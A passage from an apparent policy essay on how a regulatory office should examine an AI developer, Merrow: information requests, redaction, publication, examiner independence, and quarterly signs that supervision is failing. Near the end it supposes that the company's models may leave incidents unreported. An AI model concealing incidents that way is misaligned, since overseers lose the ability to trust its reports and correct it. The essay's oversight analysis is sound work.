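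Examiners should also request no more information than they need. They can test monitoring with customer conversations after Merrow has removed the names, and they seldom need a model's full design. They would need part of the design if a safety claim depended on it, for instance if a new architecture meant that the model no longer reasoned in readable text. Anthropic withholds all model architecture details from METR, which is understandable when the reviewer is private but too strict for a supervisor.

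Deciding what to publish is harder. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from rivals, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide alone what to withhold, because the same details may embarrass it.

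The office should write a full report for itself and a shorter one for the public, and decide what to redact after hearing Merrow's objections. It should also publish a table of the important evidence it can and can't discuss, as METR did. A few legislators with security clearance should be able to read the full report, so that someone outside the office can check whether the public version is fair.

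Merrow's supervisors should also be at least as independent as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be. That includes holding no shares in the company they assess.

### Signs that the plan is failing

Outsiders can't see the examinations, so the law should require the office to publish a page of figures each quarter: posts filled, hours spent on each risk, requests Merrow refused or answered late, and findings past their deadlines. If the office stops publishing these figures, or Merrow persuades it to redact them, the public should assume something is wrong.

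A staff shortage may be the earliest warning sign. If three of the 12 posts are still empty after six months, the office probably can't do the on-site review properly. It would be worse if examiners were leaving to work for Merrow.

By the ninth month the office should have completed its on-site review, issued at least a few findings and revised its hours. If it has found nothing at a company this complicated, its examiners have probably missed problems. Dozens of findings about paperwork would also be a bad sign, as would a finding left open for months past its deadline without a restriction or a published explanation.

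Outsiders can also compare what the office knew with what later becomes public. They should worry if a journalist, a hacked company or another developer reveals an incident at Merrow and the office can't show that it already knew. One surprise may be bad luck, but two in a year would mean that the information requests aren't working. They should also worry if Merrow announces that it has crossed a safety threshold and the office has no review under way.

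A sharp fall in reported incidents is the hardest sign to interpret. Merrow may have become safer, or its staff and models may be leaving more incidents unreported. The office can tell which only by searching a random sample of the original logs itself, and it should publish the number of unreported incidents it finds. If that number rises while Merrow's own reports fall, the company is hiding or missing more incidents.
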